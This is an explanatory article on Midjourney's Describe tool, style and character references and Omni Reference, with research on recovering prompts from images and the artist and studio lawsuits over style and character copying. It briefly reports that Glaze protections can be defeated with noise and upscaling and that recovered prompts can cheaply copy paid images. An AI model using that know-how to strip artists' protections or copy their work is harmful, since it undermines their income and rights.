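# Midjourney's Describe, style reference, character reference and image editor

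## Midjourney's prompts and the Describe tool

Midjourney is a paid program that makes pictures from written instructions, called prompts. Each prompt produces four images. A San Francisco company also called Midjourney, led by its founder David Holz, opened the program to the public in July 2022, at first only through a bot on the chat service Discord and later on a website as well. In 2023 the company began adding tools that start from a picture instead. Describe (2023) turns an image into suggested prompts. Style references and character references (2024) carry a look or a figure from one image into new ones, and the web editor (2024) changes uploaded photographs. In August 2026 Midjourney combined most of these functions in one Edit model.

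Midjourney's generator is a pure diffusion model, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation but charges 4x more*, whereas Google and OpenAI have begun to add components that build an image piece by piece. To train published diffusion models, engineers mix random noise into millions of captioned pictures, in amounts ranging from a faint grain to pure static, and a neural network learns to estimate which part of the mixture is noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise the network estimates until an image is left. A second network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which the first network takes as input at every step. Many systems also strengthen the prompt's effect by estimating the noise twice, once with the prompt (e₁) and once without it (e₀), and then using e₀ + w(e₁ − e₀) as the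 estimate. A larger w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The starting static is random, so the four pictures Midjourney makes from one prompt are different.

Midjourney does not publish its architecture, so outsiders don't know how closely it follows this recipe. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rated 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. Midjourney scored 14, tied with xAI for last place, and received no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture.

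A parameter is a setting that the user adds to the end of a prompt after two hyphens. For example, --ar 16:9 sets the shape of the image, and --raw turns down Midjourney's house style. Users can also add pictures to a prompt. With an ordinary image prompt, the picture's subject, layout and colours can all affect the result. In the community notes *v8.1... 😍😍*, Clarinet (2026) recommends image prompts for rough composition, with --iw (image weight) to set how strongly the picture influences the result. A style reference is meant to pass on a picture's look without its content, and a character reference is meant to pass on a figure's face, hair and clothes without the rest of the scene.

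Each new version of the model changes which of these inputs work. The dates below for V6, V7 and V8.1 come from Midjourney's *Version* page. The date for V5 comes from Willison's *Midjourney 5.1* (2023), and the later dates come from Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's posts.

| Version | Release | Relevance here |
|---|---|---|
| V5 | 15 March 2023 | First version to produce photorealistic images reliably; current when Describe appeared |
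| V6 | 20 December 2023 | Accepts character references; Midjourney revised Describe for it in March 2024 |
| V7 | 3 April 2025 | Replaces character reference with Omni Reference |
| V8.1 | 30 April 2026 | Second revision of Describe; the default model from 11 June 2026 |
| V8.2 | 24 July 2026 | Better image quality; the Edit model followed on 27 August |

### From image to words

Midjourney announced Describe on 4 April 2023. On the website, the user drags a picture onto the prompt bar, and four suggested prompts appear. One button copies a suggestion into the bar, where the user can edit it, and another runs all four at once. On Discord, the command is /describe, followed by an upload or a link. Running the tool again on the same picture gives different suggestions. Midjourney's help page, *Describe*, presents the tool as a source of ideas and warns that the prompts "won't precisely copy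 your image".

Describe's early results mixed accurate details with invented ones. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Flips the Formula with New Image-to-Text Generator* shows the suggestions for two photographs. For a portrait of a woman on a hillside, Describe correctly identified the polka-dot dress and the hazy light, but one suggestion named a Voigtlander 15mm lens when the photographer had used a Tamron 35mm, and another read like a San Francisco wedding photographer's caption. For a view of Mono Lake in California, two of the four suggestions put the lake in Utah. A wrong lens or camera name matters less than it seems, because these names work as style words in a prompt and a wrong one may still produce the right look.

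The company has revised the tool twice. On 8 March 2024 it announced a version for V6 with "longer, more detailed prompts, in the style of our community". *Midjourney v6* (Rodriguez y Romero, 2024) reprints the announcement. For *I just tried MidJourney’s vastly upgraded Describe feature*, a Tom's Guide reporter tried one selfie on both versions. The old version's suggestion began "tina is a woman with a beard and glasses" and ended with terms such as "dadaistic" and "manapunk". The new version described a man in a grey shirt, his thin black glasses and the bookshelf behind him. In April 2026 Midjourney's *V8.1 Alpha* post announced even longer prompts, matched to V8. *What is Midjourney V8.1 and why does the April 2026 release matter?* (2026), a guide for marketers by the Hong Kong technology firm UD, describes the change as one from strings of keywords to whole sentences. Clarinet found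 the new version better than its predecessors but still weak for close matches.

### Why a picture does not give back its prompt

The main obstacle to recovering a prompt is that the image does not contain enough information to determine it, and a better Describe would not change that. The generator can be written as a function, image = G(p, z, s), where p is the prompt, z the starting noise and s the settings. Describe tries to infer only p from the image. Some details, such as the way a head is turned, came from z, but a description will list them as if they had been in the prompt. Some words in p left no visible trace, or had an effect that other words could equally have produced, and these cases cannot be distinguished from the pixels. Midjourney's --seed parameter repeats the same starting noise, but the Describe suggestions that reviewers have printed contain no seed, and a photograph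 from a camera never had one.

*Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much the starting noise matters. Its method recovers the prompt and the noise separately. The rebuilt images scored 0.906 for similarity to the originals, against 0.804 for the strongest competing method, which recovers only a prompt. The test used photographs from the MS COCO collection and the open model Stable Diffusion 1.5. The noise does not account for the whole gap, because the new method's prompts also fit the pictures better (0.351 against 0.282 on a separate measure). Recovering the noise this way also requires access to the model's inner workings, which Midjourney's users do not have.

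Tools that recover only words search for text that fits the picture, whether or not anyone typed it. Many use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to turn images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well they match, with a maximum of 1. CLIP Interrogator, a free online tool designed around Stable Diffusion, starts with a plain caption and adds the stored phrases (artists, media, moods) that best match the picture. Users can set how many phrases it adds.

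Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023) began the academic study of recovering prompts from images in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*. They split a prompt into a subject and its modifiers, the style words that follow, and trained a separate module to recover each. Naseh, Thai and colleagues (2024) tried something similar on Midjourney in *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images*. They collected about 19 million images with their prompts from the public Discord channels and retrained CLIP on 2 million of the pairs. They also built a classifier for roughly 1,800 common modifiers, such as "octane render" and "cinematic lighting". They gave the target picture and the candidate keywords and modifiers to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, which wrote a prompt. GPT-4V then compared the image generated from that prompt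 with the target and revised the wording. The best match came after 2.7 rounds on average.

For single Midjourney images, the copies made this way scored 0.884 for CLIP similarity to the target, compared with 0.844 for CLIP Interrogator and 0.748 for BLIP2, an ordinary captioning model. Five human raters gave the copies 4.52 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for CLIP Interrogator and 3.6 for BLIP2, though they saw only five images from each setting. Copies of Getty Images stock photographs had a lower CLIP similarity, at 0.803. Each copy cost between $0.23 and $0.27, while marketplaces charge $3 to $7 for an AI-generated image and the photographs sell for $50 or more. Naseh and colleagues did not include Describe in the comparison, and they aimed to match only the original image, not its prompt.

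One of their side results, however, shows that a picture holds a good deal of information about its prompt. Given a test image, the retrained CLIP ranked the true prompt first 91.7% of the time on a test set of 10,000 pairs. But recognising the right prompt in a list is much easier than writing it from the image alone. The method in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), tested on prompts for sale for Midjourney and the OpenAI generator DALL·E, scored 0.912 for fidelity to the image and 0.814 for fidelity to the prompt. The two scales may not be strictly comparable, but a lower prompt score is what one would expect if many prompts lead to much the same picture.

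### Gareth Pugh goes in, "faceted forms" come out

In 2023, Midlibrary, an online catalogue of Midjourney styles, tested Describe on an image it had generated in V5 with the prompt "futuristic portrait by Gareth Pugh", which names a British fashion designer. Describe's suggestion opened with the meaningless phrase "paper women neos rex", followed by "sci-fi inspired futurism" and "monochrome portraits". It kept "futuristic" and "portrait" in altered form but replaced Pugh's name with "faceted forms" and "medieval-inspired", which plausibly describe the name's effect on the image. It also added Marvel Comics and a Sony camera, neither of which was in the original prompt.

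The same page has five more Midjourney images whose prompts named artists, each with one suggestion from Describe and one from CLIP Interrogator:

| Names in the original prompt | Names from Describe | Names from CLIP Interrogator |
|---|---|---|
| Gareth Pugh | no person | Marek Okon, Cate Blanchett, Holly Herndon and others |
| Ryohei Hase | Alexander Jansson, Aleksi Briclot, James Paick | WLOP, Jesper Ejsing, Wojtek Fus and others |
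| Vivienne Westwood | Sven Nordqvist, Gabriel Metsu, Alessio Albi | Erwin Olaf, Jean-Sebastien Rossbach, Stefan Koidl |
| Tyrus Wong, William Morris, Charles Angrand | none | Lin Liang, Tyrus Wong, Tom Bagshaw |
| Albrecht Dürer | none | Maria Sibylla Merian, Yoshitaka Amano and others |
| Tsutomu Nihei, Kris Kuksi | Stephan Martinière, Daniel Arsham, Yanjun Cheng | Todd Lockwood, David Kassan and others |

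Describe returned none of the original names, and CLIP Interrogator returned one, Tyrus Wong. The test used only six images, and the page prints only one of Describe's four suggestions for each, so a correct name may have appeared among the others. Results for famous works were mixed. Describe named Wong Kar-wai for a still from his film *Chungking Express*. Only CLIP Interrogator identified the Georgian artist Niko Pirosmani from one of his paintings, but its prompt produced a picture less like the original than Describe's did. Midlibrary attributes this to Midjourney not having learned Pirosmani's style, without which his name is of little use in a prompt.

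The table also shows that Describe suggested living artists in 2023, including Aleksi Briclot and Daniel Arsham. Truly (2023), in *Midjourney launched a new image tool that works in reverse*, reported that it also suggested photographers and authors, and that each name linked to a Google search. The V6 revision still suggested living artists. The Decoder's *Artists fume as new Midjourney v6 feature suggests their names for prompts* records the reaction in March 2024, when artists were already suing Midjourney over its training data. Justine Bateman called the company "nothing but thieves", and the photographer Jingna Zhang found it "dehumanizing" that her name had appeared more than 20,000 times in Midjourney. Her figure is for prompts in general, only some of which can have come from Describe. Midjourney had not responded publicly when the article appeared.

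There is too little public evidence to say whether the current version of Describe includes artists' names in its prompts. Midjourney did not mention names when it announced the V8.1 revision, and its help page refers only to "new style words". UD's sample of the new output, which describes a woman reading in a café, contains no artist's name, but the firm appears to have made the sample up as an example.

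### Copying and learning

The broader complaint is that Describe gives users the words to remake someone else's picture. Truly found people doing this with photographs within days of the launch, when only the ordinary terms of service restricted it. Midjourney's rules for external images now require users to have the necessary rights to whatever they upload. UD nonetheless advises its readers to run Describe on three competitors' images "you wish you had made" to study how the prompts are built. People use the tool the same way whether they want to copy or to learn, so a rule about purpose is hard to apply.

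Describe is poor at copying pictures, though. The Tom's Guide reporter got back a man with a completely different face, and a user who wants a picture's composition or look can get closer by attaching the picture itself. The experiments by Naseh and colleagues show that words alone can produce good copies, but only with extra tools and repeated correction. The artists' objection to the names is stronger. Describe can suggest Daniel Arsham's name for an image that had nothing to do with him, and a user who had never heard of him can then use it in every later prompt.

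Describe supplies the kind of style vocabulary that effective prompts need. In three studies with crowdsourced participants, Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen (2023) found in *Prompting AI Art* that people could judge prompts and describe a scene but lacked this vocabulary. Midlibrary recommends Describe for this reason, on the theory that Midjourney mostly suggests words it can also interpret, and hopes the tool will make people less secretive about their prompts. Shen and colleagues, however, who had prompt sellers in mind, hold that recovering a prompt violates its writer's intellectual property. Prompt FAQs, a community guide, disputes Midlibrary's theory. It says that the AI behind Describe does not "speak Midjourney", and that some suggestions fail or do not even pass the company's own moderation. Learners can test any word by running it, so this disagreement is mostly about how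 much time the tool saves.

PetaPixel and Tom's Guide also cite accessibility as a benefit, since websites need written descriptions of images for people who cannot see them. The 2023 suggestions were poorly suited to this because they contained errors a blind reader had no way to notice, such as placing Mono Lake in Utah or describing a man as a bearded woman called Tina. Later versions are more accurate, but by 2024 the major chatbots could also describe images, so this benefit no longer depended on Midjourney. Artists' names tell a blind reader little about what a photograph shows, so Midjourney could remove living artists from the suggestions without making them less useful for accessibility. Learners would still have the words for light, material and composition.

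## Style references and the imitation of artists

Describe describes a picture's look in words, which capture only part of it. A style reference takes the colours, medium, textures and lighting directly from the picture. Style references appeared at the start of February 2024 for V6 and for Niji 6, an anime model that Midjourney makes with the company Spellbrush.

The Niji release post, nijijourney's *Sref* (2024), shows why an ordinary image prompt was not enough. Its example is a girl in a sailor outfit, drawn in the style of an earlier picture of a rabbit on the moon. With that picture as an image prompt, rabbits appeared in the results even though the prompt did not mention them. With --sref, the earlier picture's subject had much less influence. A tutorial from two days later, *Midjourney v6 Consistent Style Feature (--sref)* (2024), reports a similar contrast with a drawing of two robots,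 which mostly produced more robots as an image prompt but passed on its palette as a style reference. The style reference results did not always look like illustrations, and the author sometimes had to add "illustration" to the prompt.

### Weights and versions

To use a picture as a style reference on Discord, the user types --sref and the picture's web address after the prompt. On the website, the user drags the picture into a box. Midjourney's current manual page, *Style Reference*, advises users to describe only the picture they want, with a prompt such as "Detailed portrait of a dog" rather than "the look of this image but a dog".

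A prompt can have several references with different weights. In --sref A::2 B::1 C::1, where each letter stands for an image URL, A has twice the weight of B or C. Kovalev (2025) explains in *Deep Dive into Midjourney SREF Codes* that only the proportions matter, so A supplies 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or half, of the blend.

The style weight, --sw, sets how strongly the references as a whole affect the result. It runs from 0 to 1000 and defaults to 100. According to the February 2024 tutorial, values above 100 had little extra effect in the first version. Midjourney's *Style Ref v2* announced a wider useful range. Kovalev now recommends a weight between 65 and 175 and warns that very high values can override the prompt.

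Midjourney has replaced the algorithm behind style references several times, and users can choose among the versions with --sv. Midjourney introduced this setting in *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours* and described later versions in *Style references for V7* and *Relax mode for V8 Alpha*. The latest version number comes from a user's guide, *Midjourney Sref Codes Are Version-Bound*.

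| Setting | Introduced | Midjourney's description |
|---|---|---|
| --sv 1 | February 2024 | The original, more "vibey" |
| --sv 2 | By April 2024 | More precise, with less leaking of content |
| --sv 3 | By April 2024 | Improved form of the first |
| --sv 4 | By April 2024 | Improved form of the second; default for V6 |
| --sv 6 | June 2025 | Less "subject leakage"; copes better when prompt and style differ strongly; default for V7 |
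| --sv 7 | March 2026 | Less accurate than its predecessor, but four times faster and cheaper; default for the V8 alpha |

Midjourney promised less leaking in both 2024 and 2025, which suggests the problem is hard to remove. It has not published measurements of how much leaking remains. The 2026 version gave up some accuracy for speed, and Midjourney's own guides and moderators disagreed about which version was better. Holz preferred the new one, calling it more "fun".

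### How a picture can steer the generator

Research systems can serve only as analogues for Midjourney's unpublished method. One of them, IP-Adapter, is a small add-on for Stable Diffusion. An image encoder turns the reference into a few vectors, much as the text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. At many points inside the generator, each patch of the emerging picture takes in a mixture of the prompt's vectors, weighted towards those most relevant to that patch. IP-Adapter computes a second mixture from the reference's vectors and adds it to the first:

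combined signal = T + λR

Here T is the mixture from the text, R is the mixture from the reference, and λ is a number that sets the reference's strength. At λ = 0 the reference has no effect. Midjourney's --sw similarly lets the user adjust the reference's strength, though it may work differently internally.

This design also explains why content leaks. An encoder such as CLIP learns from captions, which mostly name what a picture shows, so its vectors describe the rabbit as well as the soft colours, and the addition passes both on. *StyleKeeper* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes content leakage as a frequent fault of methods that use pictures as style prompts. Its remedy is to make an extra noise estimate that leaks content on purpose and steer the picture away from it, much as many systems steer towards a prompt.

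### Style codes

A user can also select a style by number. The parameter --sref random applies a random style and replaces the word "random" with that style's code, for example 762351716, which reproduces the style in later prompts. In April 2024, Midjourney's *Style Reference* called these numbers seeds and described the styles as coming from "an abstract range that Midjourney knows how to generate". Users could not combine codes with each other or with pictures then, but now they can. Midlibrary ran --sref random tens of thousands of times with one deliberately vague prompt and now lists more than 3,900 codes.

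Researchers have published a similar system. It uses a codebook, a fixed table of several thousand numbered visual features. An encoder describes the style of any picture as a sequence of entries from this table. A second network learns which sequences are typical and then generates new ones at random. If a number fixes the random choices, it always produces the same sequence and therefore the same style. Midjourney's early use of the word "seed" is consistent with this design but does not prove that the company uses it.

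The manual states that users cannot create a code from an uploaded image, but gives no reason. A codebook system would explain the restriction, because almost every possible style would have no code. A nine-digit number can distinguish at most a billion styles, whereas a sequence of ten entries from a table of 8,000 allows 8,000¹⁰, or about 10³⁹, combinations. Even if a style had a code, it would be hard to find, because the system only converts codes to styles.

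Midjourney's Style Creator lets users build a style code by picking their favourites from grids of sample images. According to Midjourney, the program learns from both the chosen and the ignored samples. Most styles settle after five to ten rounds. A user could choose the samples that most resemble a particular artist's work, though it is unclear how closely the resulting style would match.

A code reliably reproduces its style only with the algorithm that produced it. According to the manual, codes from before the June 2025 change need --sv 4 or a return to V6. *Midjourney Sref Codes Are Version-Bound* assigns --sv 6 to codes from V6.1, but the manual lists that setting under V7. The guide's advice to save a sample picture with each code is sound, because the picture can still be used as a reference with a newer algorithm, though the resulting style may differ.

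### Vermeer in three prompts

One of nijijourney's demonstrations used Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* as the style reference for "a girl wearing sailor outfit, holding flowers". A user could also give the same subject a look with the artist's name or with a code:

| Addition to the prompt | Source of the look | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| "by Johannes Vermeer" | What the model learned about that name in training | The model knows the name |
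| --sref and the painting's address | The painting itself | The user has a copy of the picture |
| --sref 649793 | A style in Midjourney's own system | The prompt uses the matching algorithm |

The name draws on everything the model associates with Vermeer, which may include window light and quiet rooms as well as his way of painting. The reference is a single painting with a plain dark background, so it contains no interiors for the model to draw on. The code, 649793, has no link to Vermeer. In Tom's Guide's *I tried Midjourney's wonderfully weird style feature to generate 9 images*, it turned a cup of Earl Grey by a fireplace into a pink-hued scene, and it would probably tint the sailor girl too. To approximate Vermeer's style with a code, the user would have to search for one that happened to resemble his paintings.

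Naming a style in a prompt often fails to reproduce it. Kovalev reports that Midlibrary tested more than 14,000 names and titles, including genres and techniques as well as artists, and its catalogue now holds about 5,500 named styles. A picture can succeed where a name fails, because the encoder works from the image itself. Pirosmani, from Midlibrary's Describe test, is a plausible example. But the encoder can represent a new picture only through features it learned from others, so it may capture a very unusual technique poorly.

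Artists also use the feature on their own work. A photographer writing for Midlibrary welcomed it as a way to give Midjourney images the style of his own pictures. The Niji announcement included a bracketed request to "please be respectful about the works of living artists", but the software did not enforce it.

### The list of 4,700 names

The main legal test of style imitation began before style references existed. In January 2023, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in a federal court in California. Seven more artists later joined, and the group added Runway AI as a defendant. They say the companies copied their works from LAION, a set of web addresses and captions for billions of pictures, to train image generators.

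The artists suing Midjourney also object to its use of their names. In February 2022 Holz posted a link on Discord to a "Midjourney Style List" of more than 4,700 artists, including five of the plaintiffs: Andersen, Ortiz, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye and Grzegorz Rutkowski. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, which represents the plaintiffs, argues in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant Midjourney, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Holz urged customers to use these names and that Midjourney displayed the results in its online showcase. The plaintiffs base two claims on this under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. The first, false endorsement, is that buyers would think the artists had approved the product. The second is that Midjourney profits when its users imitate the artists' trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognise a product's maker.

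Midjourney replied that the list was accurate and implied no endorsement, and cited a Discord message in which Holz said the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering". It also invoked free speech and the right to use a name to refer to its owner. Against the trade dress claim, it argued that the artists had described their styles too broadly and were seeking a monopoly over common artistic elements. The complaint describes Andersen's work as simple, cartoony and often black and white, and Brom's as gritty, dark fantasy. It describes Kaye's work more narrowly, as three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked with a thin pen, each showing a moment from her life.

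In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), issued on 12 August, Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed both claims to continue. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On the endorsement claim, he found it plausible that the list and the showcase together misled consumers. He deferred the question of whether consumers were actually confused, and much of the free speech defence, until there was more evidence.

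He allowed the trade dress claim on narrower grounds than a right to a style. He agreed that some of the descriptions were "vague and possibly overbroad" on their own, and wrote that the artists have no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". The claim survived because he read the descriptions together with the example images, the use of the artists' names, and the allegation that a CLIP model inside Midjourney acts as a database of each artist's look. He rejected, for now, the argument that the styles were functional and so unprotectable. He also accepted that Midjourney might control the imitations enough to be liable for them, since it allegedly supplied the CLIP model and promoted prompts with artists' names.

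In a footnote, he acknowledged a leading trademark treatise, according to which courts "have almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style. He thought the earlier cases did not readily fit allegations about names and a CLIP database, and postponed the issue.

Midjourney asked the judge to reconsider whether the artists had identified the elements of their trade dress. He refused on 30 September 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Clarification or Reconsideration* (2024). He wrote that Midjourney could get those details by sending the artists written questions, and then challenge the claim at summary judgment, where a judge decides issues that need no trial.

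PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that a September 2026 order set the summary judgment hearing for 29 September 2027, when the judge will also consider whether the plaintiffs can represent other artists as a class. There is no trial date. The copyright claims continue against all four companies, and the Lanham Act claims continue against Midjourney.

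### When the user types no name

The amended complaint Orrick considered in 2024 predates --sref, and his two orders do not address the feature. The false endorsement claim would be hard to extend to it because a user who attaches a painting types no name, and Midjourney does not say that the painter approved. The proposed class for the Lanham Act claims covers only artists who were on the list and whose names users put into prompts.

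Trade dress concerns the look of a work, so it could in principle cover a copy made without naming the artist. But the claim survived with support from the names list and the supposed database. When users upload a reference, they supply the look themselves. The artists would need to show that Midjourney has enough control because it provides the means of transferring that look, and that buyers would recognise the result as a particular artist's work. Kaye's comics seem a better candidate for such a claim than Rutkowski's "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style", because that description fits many painters.

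The copyright claims about training apply whichever tool a user chooses, but only if the artist's work was in the training data. An artist absent from both the data and the list would fall outside every class in that complaint, even if --sref imitated her style perfectly. She might have a narrower claim, because uploading her picture makes a copy that the user may have had no right to make. The output could also infringe if it reproduced protected parts of the picture, such as a distinctive figure or arrangement. Better control of leaking makes style references more useful for imitation, but it also makes this kind of copying less likely, so the imitation is harder to challenge under copyright.

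There is fairly good evidence that image models can imitate artists when prompted with their names. The artists' lawyers cite a 2023 study in which Stephen Casper and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to imitate 70 professional digital artists, then used CLIP to match each imitation to one of the 70. On average, 81% of the matches were correct, compared with about 1.4% expected by chance. CLIP is a questionable test here because early versions of Stable Diffusion used a CLIP text encoder to process prompts. A correct match also does not show that buyers would be confused. The study tested names, so its result cannot be applied to style references.

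### Style and lost work

US copyright protects particular works but not ideas or methods, and it mostly doesn't protect a style apart from any particular picture. The usual argument for this rule is that artists learn by imitation. If the first person to paint in a certain manner owned it, later painters would need permission to work in a genre. Midjourney makes a version of this argument when it warns about a monopoly, and the argument has force because several of the descriptions in the complaint would cover thousands of illustrators.

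Artists reply that a human imitator needs years of practice and then sells only his own limited time, while anyone who has one of an illustrator's pictures can use a style reference to produce four imitations in seconds. They add that a client who wanted that look may no longer hire her, and that buyers may mistake the imitations for her work. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office accepted part of this argument, saying that imitation of style can harm a creator's market even when no output closely resembles a particular work. The following month, two federal judges in California disagreed with each other about whether such indirect competition counts against an AI company.

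That argument concerns whether copying works to train a model was fair use, so it does little to help an artist whose pictures were used only as references. She could lose just as much income, but she has no obvious claim under existing law for the style alone. A new right could give her one, but it would also lead to disputes over where one style ends and another begins. In 2024 the Copyright Office advised Congress against protecting style in a proposed law on digital replicas.

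Some artists instead protect their work with tools such as Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago. It makes small changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that cause an image encoder to encode it as a different style. Glaze is mainly meant to spoil models retrained on an artist's work. Robert Hönig and colleagues found in 2024 that an imitator could largely defeat Glaze and similar tools by adding faint noise to the pictures, then running them through an ordinary upscaling program. In their tests, human judges often rated the imitations about as good as those made from unprotected art.

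Those experiments involved retraining open models, so they do not show what happens when a user gives Midjourney one glazed picture as a style reference. The changes might disrupt Midjourney's encoder, but Glaze's developers cannot tune them against the system because Midjourney keeps it private. An artist also has to protect a picture before publishing it, while an imitator can keep the file and try each new removal method as it appears.

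## Character references and the copying of characters

Copyright protects a distinctive character such as Batman, but rarely a style. In March 2024, a month after the first style references, Midjourney released character references, which carry a figure from one picture into others. Before then, users could make one good picture of a character but had great trouble making another of the same character. The company hoped people would use the feature to build stories and worlds.

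The prompt "a man with blue hair" fits many faces, and Midjourney starts from random static, so each run gives a different man. Reusing the same static with --seed doesn't help much, because a new scene needs a new prompt, which usually changes the man too. A longer description narrows the range of faces but can't specify a single one.

### A blue-haired man in two scenes

To use a character reference, the user types --cref and a picture's web address after the prompt. Midjourney's *Introducing Character References* describes the feature as similar to an ordinary image prompt, but focused on the character's traits. The character weight, --cw, runs from 0 to 100. At 100, the default, Midjourney uses the face, hair and clothes from the reference, and at 0 it uses only the face.

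The example in the 2024 manual page, Midjourney's *Character Reference*, is a picture of a blue-haired man, which the company combines with the prompt "illustration of a man sitting in a cafe". Suppose an illustrator wants a second scene in which the same man stands in a harbour in a yellow raincoat:

| Scene | Prompt | Taken from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Café | illustration of a man sitting in a cafe --cref URL --cw 100 | Face, hair and clothes |
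| Harbour | illustration of a man with blue hair and a yellow raincoat, standing in a harbour --cref URL --cw 0 | Face |

The second prompt has to mention the blue hair because the reference no longer reliably supplies it at --cw 0. At --cw 100, the man's old clothes would conflict with the raincoat. Using the original picture as the reference both times is safer than using the café picture for the harbour, because every copy adds small errors. A style reference in both prompts would help keep the drawing style the same.

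Midjourney said that character reference worked best with pictures made in Midjourney, preferably of one character, and that it would not copy exact dimples, freckles or T-shirt logos. The company also said that the feature was not designed for photographs of real people and would distort them. These limits matter less for a picture book than for a comic whose heroine has a scar or a badge that readers look for in every panel.

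### Omni Reference

Omni Reference, which replaced character reference in V7, accepts objects, vehicles and non-human creatures as well as people, so the illustrator could also keep the man's bicycle or dog the same. The right-hand column below is based on Midjourney's current manual page, *Omni Reference*.

| | Character reference | Omni Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | --cref | --oref |
| Reference images | One or more | One, though it can show several figures |
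| Strength | --cw, 0 to 100, default 100 | --ow, 1 to 1000, default 100 |
| Effect of a low setting | Keeps the face, frees hair and clothes | Keeps less detail from the reference |
| Freckles and logos | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Photographs of real people | "Not designed" for them | No warning about distortion |

Midjourney advises users to keep --ow below 400, because higher values can give unpredictable results, unless the prompt has a very high --stylize value, which increases Midjourney's own artistic influence and so competes with the reference. An image made with Omni Reference takes twice as much processing time as an ordinary V7 image, and subscribers pay for that time. The manual describes no Omni Reference setting that isolates the face, so to change the man's clothes, the illustrator would lower the weight and describe the features she wants to keep. Later versions use the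 Edit model for this work, and adding an omni reference still makes the prompt run in V7.

In its 2024 manual page on character reference, Midjourney warned that the feature would distort real people. The Omni Reference page has no such warning. It describes putting a "person" into an image and prohibits abusive pictures of public or private individuals. The change suggests that Midjourney expected the new feature to produce recognisable likenesses, though the company doesn't say how good they are.

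### How a program can keep a face

One published way to reproduce a face from a single picture is InstantID, a free add-on for Stable Diffusion that Qixun Wang and colleagues released in January 2024. It first uses a face recognition network, the kind of program that matches a traveller to a passport photograph, to turn the face into a vector. Training moves the vectors for photographs of the same person close together and those for different people apart, so the network learns to disregard lighting and expression.

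InstantID feeds this vector to the generator the way IP-Adapter feeds in a style, so the R in T + λR comes from face recognition instead of a general description of the picture. A second component uses the positions of five points (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth) to place the face in the new image. Since the vector describes only a face, the prompt can set the clothes and the scene, much as with --cw 0. A system would need a general image encoder such as CLIP to copy the clothes as well.

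A face recognition network doesn't need the exact position of each freckle, which would explain one of --cref's limits. But such a network learns from photographs of real people, so a system built on it should handle those photographs well, and Midjourney said --cref would distort them. Together with the company's comparison of --cref to ordinary image prompts, this suggests that --cref relied mainly on a general encoder. Omni Reference must also use something broader than face recognition, because it can copy objects such as bicycles.

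Researchers usually measure character consistency by the cosine similarity between the face-recognition vectors of the reference and the result. This measure favours methods like InstantID, which give the generator the same kind of vector that the measure compares. No published comparison of this kind appears to include Midjourney, and the company gives no figures of its own. The evidence for how well its features preserve a face therefore comes mostly from users' impressions.

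### Yoda and Spider-Man

These parameters don't distinguish between an author's own character and someone else's, such as Darth Vader. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery did the same on 4 September. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls Midjourney a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. The two studios want damages of up to $150,000 per work and an order barring Midjourney from offering its image service without measures to protect copyright.

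The complaint pairs dozens of Midjourney's pictures with pictures from the studios. Midjourney produced Yoda for the prompt "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" and Spider-Man for "Superhero fight scene", which names no character. The second example is more damaging, because a user who types those words hasn't chosen to copy anyone. The studios print only a selected result, so readers can't tell from the complaint how often this happens. They also cite tests by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, who got Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from the single word "screencap". Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025) has a similar example in which "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Superman, Batman and the Flash.

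The law supports the studios' claims much more than those of the artists in the suit over style. In a 2015 case about the Batmobile, the federal appeals court for the western states held that copyright protects a character who has physical as well as conceptual qualities, stays recognisable from one appearance to the next and is especially distinctive. The studios describe their characters in nearly the same words. Because this protection doesn't depend on any single picture, it still applies when the character appears in a new pose or setting. A character reference works only if the figure stays recognisable, so the better it reproduces someone else's character, the stronger the case for infringement.

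In their allegations, Disney and Universal never mention character references, Omni Reference or uploaded pictures, though Midjourney had offered such tools for more than a year. They cite text prompts, searches of Midjourney's public gallery and users' posts as evidence, and attribute the copies to the company's training on their films. Warner's examples of Superman and Batman also use text prompts, and its complaint about Midjourney's video tool concerns pictures Midjourney had generated.

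### The fair use defence

In its formal answer to Disney and Universal in August 2025, Midjourney (2025) defended the training as fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It argued that its models extract statistical patterns from billions of pictures and build each new image from scratch, which it called "quintessentially transformative". It cited the June 2025 rulings in suits against Meta and Anthropic, in which both judges called AI training highly transformative.

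Those rulings help Midjourney defend its training more than its pictures. Even if training on *Star Wars* is fair use, a picture of Yoda may still infringe copyright. The authors who sued Anthropic did not allege that its chatbot had given users copies of their books, and the judge wrote that the case would have been different if they had. The studios' main evidence against Midjourney is the pictures it gives its users.

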